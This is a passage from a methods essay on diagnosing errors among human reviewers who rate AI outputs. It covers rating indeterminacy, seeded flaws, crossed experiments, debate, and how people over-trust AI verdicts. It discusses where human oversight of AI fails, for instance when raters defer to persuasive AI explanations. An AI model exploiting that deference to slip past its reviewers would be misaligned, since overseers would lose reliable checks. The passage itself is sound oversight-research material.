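A single reviewer may also think that several labels are reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to missing context and incomplete definitions of terms such as "toxic". Most rating tasks make people choose one label, so the other labels they consider reasonable aren't recorded.

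Suppose 50% of reviewers think only "unsafe" is reasonable for an item, 20% think only "safe" is, and 30% accept both and choose at random. The item then gets 65% "unsafe" labels. It would get the same share if every reviewer accepted both labels but chose "unsafe" 65% of the time. The reviewers would then agree completely about the item, but any two of them would give matching labels only 54.5% of the time. Applying consensus theory to a set of such items would give an estimated competence of 0.3.

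Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't distinguish such cases unless the instructions tell people what to do when several labels seem reasonable. They recommend adding a clearly defined "maybe" option. If that isn't possible, reviewers can give a "response set" of every label they consider reasonable.

They then tested how much this matters when choosing a language model to replace human raters. Across 11 rating tasks and eight models, they selected models either by agreement with people's forced choices or by using response sets. The models selected using forced choices performed up to 30% worse. In a task on toxic comments, the model that ranked first using response sets ranked second to last using forced choices.

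However, the researchers simulated the response sets rather than collecting them from people. They assumed different probabilities that someone who had chosen one label would also have accepted the other. The experiment therefore shows how badly forced choices can mislead under these assumptions, but not how often human reviewers accept several labels. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for a small sample of items would help to estimate that. In the simulations, 100 items with both kinds of answer were enough to choose models almost as well as with complete response sets.

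### Telling a mistake from a different standard

Statistical models can identify camps among reviewers. Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder (2014) describe later versions of consensus theory that allow for several camps, each with its own set of correct answers. But finding two camps doesn't show whether they differ because of a misconception or because they apply different standards. In the example with four reviewers, Reviewers 1 and 2 agreed with each other more than with Reviewers 3 and 4 because they shared a misconception, but they would have produced the same labels if they had been applying a different standard.

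Repeated items also can't distinguish a misconception from a standard, since a reviewer can apply either one consistently. To tell them apart, an organisation needs evidence about how reviewers arrive at their labels.

| What to do | Suggests a mistake | Suggests a different standard |
|---|---|---|
| Point out a fact the reviewer may have missed | They change their label | They already knew it and keep their label |
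| Compare their fitted rule with the instructions | The rule breaks an explicit instruction | The instructions leave the point open |
| Have them write down their standard in advance | Their labels depart from it | Their labels on new items follow it |
| Ask them to apply a colleague's standard | They can't reproduce the colleague's labels | They can |

None of these is conclusive alone. A reviewer may change a label just to please whoever pointed out the fact. Someone who breaks an explicit instruction may have understood it and disagreed, or may never have read it. A combination is more convincing. If Psychiatrist A could reproduce C's scores after learning C's rule, and each kept to their own rule on new responses, it would be hard to argue that either had misread the chatbot's responses.

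A standard can also depend on a mistaken factual belief. A reviewer might insist on reminders that a chatbot isn't a professional because they think reminders stop people from relying on it too much. A trial could test this. If reminders don't have that effect, a reviewer who cares only about overreliance should drop the requirement, but one who thinks users are entitled to honesty has no reason to.

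We should therefore not conclude too quickly that a question has no single answer. Psychiatrist B remarked that "there's no blood test for a good response", but whether a response makes a person more likely to seek help is a question of fact, even if the outcome takes months to emerge and nobody records it. Whether a chatbot must always state that it isn't a professional is partly a question of policy. We have the strongest case that a question has no single answer when reviewers have the same facts, understand the instructions and apply their own standards consistently but still disagree, and the policy doesn't specify which standard to use.

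In that situation, an estimate of D would measure only how close a reviewer is to the most common view, and training the other reviewers to match that view would mean choosing it without saying so. Jafari and colleagues suggest that experts declare their framework before they begin, so that developers can separate the ratings by framework. They also recommend more cautious system behaviour or human review where experts disagree most.

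## Changing the information reviewers get to find the cause of their errors

Giving reviewers a fact they may have missed and checking whether they change their labels can show, over many items, whether their errors come from missing information or inconsistency. Having them label the same items again doesn't settle this. For example, a reviewer who can't see the file that names the password method may have to guess whether the code is safe, and may guess differently next week. Their labels will look as unstable as those of a careless colleague who had the file.

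### Guesses that look like lapses

An organisation can tell these two reviewers apart by supplying the file and repeating the items. In an invented example, a reviewer's labels match on 68% of repeated items without the file and on 82% with it. By the earlier formula, the flip rate falls from 20% to 10%, so missing information caused half of the apparent instability. The other half persists even with the file and needs another explanation.

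Half may be an underestimate, because the formula assumes flips are equally likely on every item, when guessing concentrates them on the items the reviewer guesses at. Suppose the reviewer guesses at random on 44% of items and has a flip rate of 10% on the rest. The labels again match on 68% of items, but the average flip rate is 27.5%. If the file stops the guessing, the average falls to 10%, which removes nearly two-thirds of the instability.

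Missing information doesn't always make reviewers inconsistent. A reviewer who approves everything without a visible flaw will give the same label each time, however much the screen leaves out. Karelaia and Hogarth found that people can use cues about equally well whether or not the cues closely predict the outcome. Giving the file to a reviewer with a fixed default would change their settled answers but not their flip rate, so the analyst has to look at both.

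Reviewers also improve with practice, so comparing their results before and after the change isn't enough to show that the new information helped. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), crowdworkers checked the facts in sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Between the first and third waves of the study, the average accuracy of raters working without help rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. If an organisation had introduced a new tool in between, it would probably have attributed the gain to the tool. Some reviewers should therefore repeat the items with an irrelevant file of the same length in place of the relevant one, since any extra file can hint that something is wrong.

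### A crossed experiment

An organisation can change three things about a review: the evidence on the screen (such as test results, source documents or the full transcript), the reviewer's training in how to read it, and the time allowed. A crossed experiment tries all eight combinations, because testing one change at a time can miss the cause. Suppose reviewers are right on 60% of seeded items with neither evidence nor training, 62% with evidence alone, 60% with training alone and 80% with both. Neither change would appear to matter much in separate tests, because reviewers need both the evidence and the training to read it.

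The evidence and time a reviewer gets can vary from item to item, but training has to vary between reviewers because a reviewer can't unlearn it between items. Each reviewer should see both copies of an item under the same conditions, since they may remember what the file contained. Other reviewers see that item under the other conditions.

| Cause | What should help | Flip rate | Settled answers | Captured weights | Accuracy on seeded items |
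|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information, and the reviewer guesses | Evidence | Falls | Appear where there were none | New evidence gains weight | Rises |
| Missing information, and the reviewer has a default answer | Evidence | Stays low | Change | New evidence gains weight | Rises |
| Missing knowledge | Training, often with evidence | Changes little | Change | Move towards the cues taught | Rises |
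| Lapses | Time | Falls | Stay the same | Stay the same, but the rule fits better | Rises |
| A different standard | A clearer policy | Changes little | Change only with the policy | Change only with the policy | Depends on whose standard set the answers |

These predictions follow from how the causes are defined, and the experiments described below test them only in part. Accuracy rises in most rows, so a gain in accuracy identifies the cause only if the analyst also knows which change produced it. Raw captured weights are better for comparison than standardised ones, which grow whenever a reviewer becomes less erratic. Extra time is the hardest change to interpret, since a reviewer may use it to look something up instead of reading more carefully. Recording what reviewers open helps to show which they did.

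Combined effects take more data to detect than single effects. With the same number of judgements in each cell, the estimate of how much training changes the effect of evidence has twice the standard error of the estimate for evidence alone, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many judgements. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, planned their experiment around such a combined effect. They crossed five ways of informing judges with two kinds of prior belief. They calculated that they needed at least 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, and they recruited 507.

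### Seeded items and real failures

Organisers can make seeded items by planting a flaw in a clean output, as the researchers did with the MD5 code. They can also pay for a thorough audit of a few ordinary outputs, or save old ones whose flaws were found later. They should include outputs known to be sound, or a reviewer who rejects everything will get a perfect score.

A reviewer who catches all 50 planted flaws could still be missing up to 6% of flaws like them, at the 95% confidence level. The answer key may also contain mistakes. If a reviewer is right 90% of the time and the key is wrong on 5% of items, the reviewer's measured accuracy will be 86% when the two err independently. If the reviewer makes all of the key's mistakes as well as some others, the measured accuracy will be 95%. The answers in Jain and colleagues' study came from high-quality human raters, who could have shared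 some misconceptions with the people graded against those answers.

A more serious problem is that seeded items may be easier than the failures that matter. In the same study, the majority vote of human raters was right on 71.3% of the 280 sentences that were hardest for an AI fact-checker, while the published totals imply about 82% on the other 1,638. The gap could be much wider for flaws that nobody has yet recognised. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of familiar kinds of flaws and 10% of unfamiliar ones. If all the seeded flaws are familiar but 80% of real flaws are unfamiliar, the reviewer will catch 90% of the seeded flaws but only 26% of the real ones.

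The share of flawed items matters too, because reviewers who often find flaws have more reason to keep looking. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Confirmation Bias* that people gain nothing by trusting an AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time, so oversight experiments with such an AI can't directly show how much people defer to one that is usually right. Planted flaws should therefore be rare, even though reviewers must then judge more items before anyone can estimate how often they catch flaws.

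### Checks that use a known contrast

An organisation may not know the correct label for any item but still know that one group of outputs should be worse than another. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) use this idea in *When No Benchmark Exists* to test automated safety scoring in settings without a labelled benchmark, such as public services in Norway. In their system, one AI model questions the model under test, and another grades the conversation. They check whether the scores respond to a known difference in safety, depend mainly on the model under test, and stay stable when the test is repeated.

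For the known difference, Gautam and colleagues compared ordinary models with copies that no longer tended to refuse harmful requests. With reasonably capable questioners and graders, a randomly chosen run of the ordinary model scored higher than one of the altered model at least 89% of the time. The model under test was also the largest source of variation in scores. Its effect size was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the questioner and 0.25 for the grader, on a scale where 1 means that a factor explains all the variation the other factors leave unexplained.

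The evidence for stability is weaker than it looks, because it compares an average of nine runs with an average of ten that includes those nine. For ordinary models, a single run was 8.3 points from the ten-run average on a 100-point scale, and a nine-run average was only 0.9 points from it. Leaving one run out always moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it, so the 0.9 follows from the 8.3 however the scores behaved. If runs are independent, a new ten-run average would typically be about three points from the long-run value.

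Gautam and colleagues tested their checks on automated graders, so using them on people extends their work. An organisation could mix outputs from an ordinary model and an altered one, hide which is which, and see whether each reviewer rates the altered model's outputs as riskier. This would reveal a reviewer who had the severity scale backwards, which repeat ratings and agreement between reviewers cannot do. The organisation could then measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from the outputs and how much from the reviewers.

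A reviewer can pass this test without understanding danger. The altered model rarely refuses, so someone who only looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would tell the two groups apart almost perfectly. A stricter test would use closer contrasts, such as two versions of a program that differ only in how they scramble passwords. Gautam and colleagues caution that passing their checks doesn't show that a score reflects safety in real use. They also report severe cases separately from the average, which matters because their smallest grader gave a low severity or a pass to 44% of the cases that the strongest one rated critical or high.

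### When research makes a wrong answer firmer

Giving reviewers more to read can make them more confident in a mistake. In Recchia and colleagues' main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, they first stated how confident they were in each answer. They then read GPT-4's answer and gave a new estimate, spent about 20 minutes researching online, and gave a final estimate. They knew the AI was usually but not always right, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

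The list didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both groups would have done slightly better by accepting every answer the AI gave. After their research, people were more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, though their confidence in those rose less. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for it. Experts thought only 39% of the AI's suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

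Recchia and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for and favour information that fits what they already believe. The experiment can't fully separate this from a lack of knowledge, because everyone in the randomised comparison read the AI's answer before researching. People who had never seen it might have reached the same wrong conclusion from the same web pages. Ten other people worked without AI help, but they were too few for a reliable comparison and weren't randomly assigned. A group that did its research first and read the AI's answer afterwards would be a better test.

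In the crossed experiment, a falling flip rate therefore doesn't always mean that accuracy has improved. Suppose a reviewer is undecided about items where the AI is wrong and labels them at random. Accuracy and repeat agreement are both 50%. After research, the reviewer accepts the AI's wrong answer 80% of the time, so repeat agreement rises to 68% but accuracy falls to 20%. Without seeded items, this would look the same as if the research had supplied information the reviewer lacked.

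Seeing both sides of a question may help reviewers. The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), details a preliminary experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5. Half of them first read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers. The AI alone was right 75% of the time, people who had read the arguments 73%, and those who hadn't 69%. Talking to the AI multiplied the odds people gave to its preferred answer by about 2.9 if they had read both arguments and by about 5 if they hadn't. Those who had read them also did better when the AI was wrong, though the researchers hadn't planned that comparison.

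Carro and colleagues found more support for debate. Their participants judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, people were right 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3% beforehand. A conversation with a single AI arguing for one answer barely changed accuracy (51.3% before and 48.8% after). But the debate group happened to start well below chance, so it had more room to improve. With roughly 100 people in each group, the nine-point gap in final accuracy could be due to chance.

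### Knowledge that people have and the AI lacks

An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues seemed to show that people could supervise an AI just by talking to it, because people working with an AI answered difficult questions better than people or the AI did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed 399 of those question attempts, from a test of factual knowledge. People sent the AI an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that many people answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted what the AI told them.

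That strategy can produce high scores without anyone checking the AI's work. Suppose an AI is right on 70% of four-choice questions, regardless of which ones a person knows. Someone who knows 30% of the answers and guesses the rest will be right 47.5% of the time alone and 79% of the time with the AI. On harder questions, where the person knows only 5% of the answers, the pair will score 71.5%, barely better than the AI alone, because the person only catches errors on questions they could already answer.

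The reanalysis doesn't prove that people worked this way, since anyone would send more messages about a question they found hard. It also doesn't explain why participants in Bowman and colleagues' original study did well on a second task, which involved long stories they had no time to read in full. On that task, the number of messages had no clear relationship with accuracy, and prior knowledge would have helped little.

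### The case for combining human and AI judgement

People's knowledge can still make a combined system more accurate than the AI alone if it is used where the AI is weak. Jain and colleagues had their AI fact-checker rate each sentence 50 times and measured its confidence by how much its answers agreed. Overall, the AI was right on 87.7% of sentences and the majority vote of human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using human ratings for those sentences and AI ratings for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

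Jain and colleagues then compared different kinds of help for human raters in a ten-group experiment similar to the evidence part of the crossed design. On the 280 hard sentences, raters without help were right 71.3% of the time when the AI's rating was right and 61.5% when it was wrong. Raters who saw the AI's search results and quotations from its sources, but not its conclusions, scored 79.3% and 64.0%. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided ones when it was wrong. Showing raters two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference in either case, perhaps because there was too much to read.

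With human raters who saw the evidence, the combined system reached 91.3%. Practice may account for much of that last gain, because many of these raters had taken part before, and practised raters without any help later reached 90.3%. By then, showing them evidence no longer improved their ratings, and showing them verdicts with confidence scores made their ratings worse. All the raters could search the web themselves, so the evidence display may have made up for weak search skills that later improved. Jain and colleagues also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the gain may be somewhat smaller on new sentences.

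Another argument for involving people applies when the correct answer depends on values. In a post about this research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that human input will remain necessary for checking whether an AI follows human values. A commenter objected that people answer differently in different contexts and sometimes reject their own answers on reflection. Bridgers agreed that hurried answers can misrepresent what people value, but replied that an action no human would endorse, even under the best conditions, can't be in line with human values. Both therefore accept that a single quick label is weak evidence of what someone values.

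The main objection to AI assistance is that it can replace people's independent errors with errors they share with the AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater given a persuasive explanation might always defer to it, which would remove the benefit of having a human rater. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), earlier studies found that AI-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries and code, but that the AI critics sometimes invented problems.

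The damage from showing a reviewer an AI's verdict may not show up in the reviewer's accuracy. Suppose the reviewer and the AI are each right 80% of the time and err independently, so both are wrong on 4% of items. If the reviewer then sees the AI's verdict and adopts it on three-quarters of items, chosen at random, the reviewer is still right 80% of the time, but both are now wrong on 16% of items, four times as many as before.

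| | Unassisted | With the AI's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Reviewer and AI both wrong | 4% | 16% |
| Agreement between two such reviewers | 68% | 86% |
| Accuracy that consensus theory would infer | 80% | 92% |

The reviewers also seem more competent because they agree with each other more. An organisation can limit this problem by recording each reviewer's own label before showing any AI output, showing evidence without a verdict, and keeping some reviewers unassisted. It can then compare the assisted and unassisted groups on items where the AI is known to be wrong.

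### Matching the remedy to the cause

The simplest remedy for random lapses is to average repeated labels. If a reviewer has a flip rate of 20% and labels each item three times independently, the majority label will differ from their settled answer only about 10% of the time. A vote among different reviewers may improve accuracy less, because they can share errors. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, individual judges were right about 61% of the time after a debate. A group vote was right 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy.

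Another remedy is to replace the reviewer's ratings with a rule fitted to them, which Doherty and colleagues describe as a way to bring out the consistent policy beneath inconsistent judgements. However, the analyst may get a different rule by fitting it to a different round of ratings. *Reliability of actual and predicted judgments across time* had 33 students rate 50 proposed power plants or other utilities twice, two weeks apart, and compared the stability of their ratings with that of predictions from models of each student. Before relying on a rule, an organisation can check its stability by fitting it separately to two rounds of ratings and comparing the results.

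Reviewers who lack information need better evidence or tools, and discussion is a poor substitute when nobody present has the missing fact. The method in *Judgment Sieve* (Chen, 2023) measures how ambiguous each item seems and how much people disagree about it, then adds context to ambiguous items and arranges discussion for disputed ones. Among the most uncertain tenth of online comments rated for toxicity, this reduced ambiguity by 25.7% and disagreement by 11.2%. In a simulation, giving every item the same treatment reduced one kind of uncertainty but increased the other. The study measured uncertainty, so it can't show that the ratings became more correct.

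Training is the remedy for missing knowledge, and the best evidence for it comes from fields where people eventually learn the answers. In a study summarised by the Brunswik Society (2022), ten students made 120 judgements of how interested classes were in their subject. They then saw graphs of how they had weighted the cues and how the cues actually related to class interest. When they repeated the judgements, they tracked actual class interest more closely, though practice may explain part of this. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) tested training in geopolitical forecasting, and Open Philanthropy's *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* reports that one hour of it noticeably improved accuracy. Safety trainers usually can't show reviewers how the cues relate to real harm, but they can teach facts that experts have established independently, such as which password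 methods attackers can break, and test reviewers on seeded items that depend on those facts.

When reviewers hold different standards, someone with authority over policy has to choose between them. Giving reviewers more evidence or time may make each apply their own standard more faithfully, which could increase disagreement. After the policy changes, testing reviewers on a new set of disputed items will show whether they now apply it the same way.

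### A study plan for one team

The following plan is for an invented team of 16 people who review AI-written code and sometimes miss security flaws.

| Part of the study | Plan |
|---|---|
| Reviewers | 8 chosen at random for training before the study, and 8 who receive it afterwards |
| Items | 160 ordinary code changes and 40 seeded ones, of which 20 contain a flaw |
| Evidence | Relevant test results and files for half of the items, and irrelevant ones of the same length for the rest |
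| Time | 4 minutes for half of the items and 8 for the rest, crossed with evidence |
| Repeats | 80 ordinary items per reviewer, at least two weeks later and under the same conditions |
| Answers | A safe-or-unsafe label, a risk score from 0 to 10, and a statement of confidence |

The organiser rotates the items so that two trained and two untrained reviewers see each item under every combination of evidence and time. Each reviewer completes 280 reviews, which takes 28 hours. Before the study begins, someone codes the cues in every item, including those that appear only in the extra files. This person doesn't see the ratings. The analyst later fits one rule to the whole team's risk scores from reviews with the relevant files and another to the scores from reviews without them, then checks whether the new cues have more weight in the first rule.

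With 640 repeated pairs on each side, the study has about an 80% chance of detecting a seven-point change in repeat agreement due to evidence or time. A change in the share of planted flaws that reviewers catch would have to be about 15 points to be detected as reliably. The effect of training is harder to assess because the study compares only eight people with eight others. If reviewers' repeat agreement has a standard deviation of eight points, training would have to change it by about 12 points. These figures are approximate, and the analysis should allow for answers being more alike when they come from the same reviewer or concern the same item. For one reviewer, even a 20-point change could easily go undetected, so the results should guide decisions about the team, not individuals.

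The team should agree on its decision rules before anyone sees the results, and count a difference as real only if its 95% interval excludes zero.

| Result | Likely cause | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence raises repeat agreement and the catch rate in both groups | Missing information | Show the files by default |
| Evidence raises the catch rate clearly more among trained reviewers | Missing knowledge | Train everyone before adding files |
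| Time raises repeat agreement, and the majority label on each item rarely changes | Lapses | Allow more time, or add a second independent review |
| Repeat agreement is above 90% throughout, but reviewers split into stable camps | Probably different standards | Interview both camps, then have the policy's owner rule on the disputed items |
| Evidence raises repeat agreement but lowers the catch rate | False reassurance | Don't adopt the new display, and ask reviewers how they read it |

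If more than one rule applies, the team can start with the cheapest remedy and test it on half of the reviewers, using new seeded items. If no rule applies, the effects may be too small for a study of this size to detect, or the reviewers may need a kind of evidence the study did not include.

The team can reduce the cost of later rounds by having an AI rate every item and people rate only some of them. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, shows how to calculate how many AI and human ratings are needed for a chosen chance of detecting an effect, and recommends assigning more human ratings to the types of item where AI ratings predict human ratings poorly. The human reviewers should not see the AI's ratings before giving their own.
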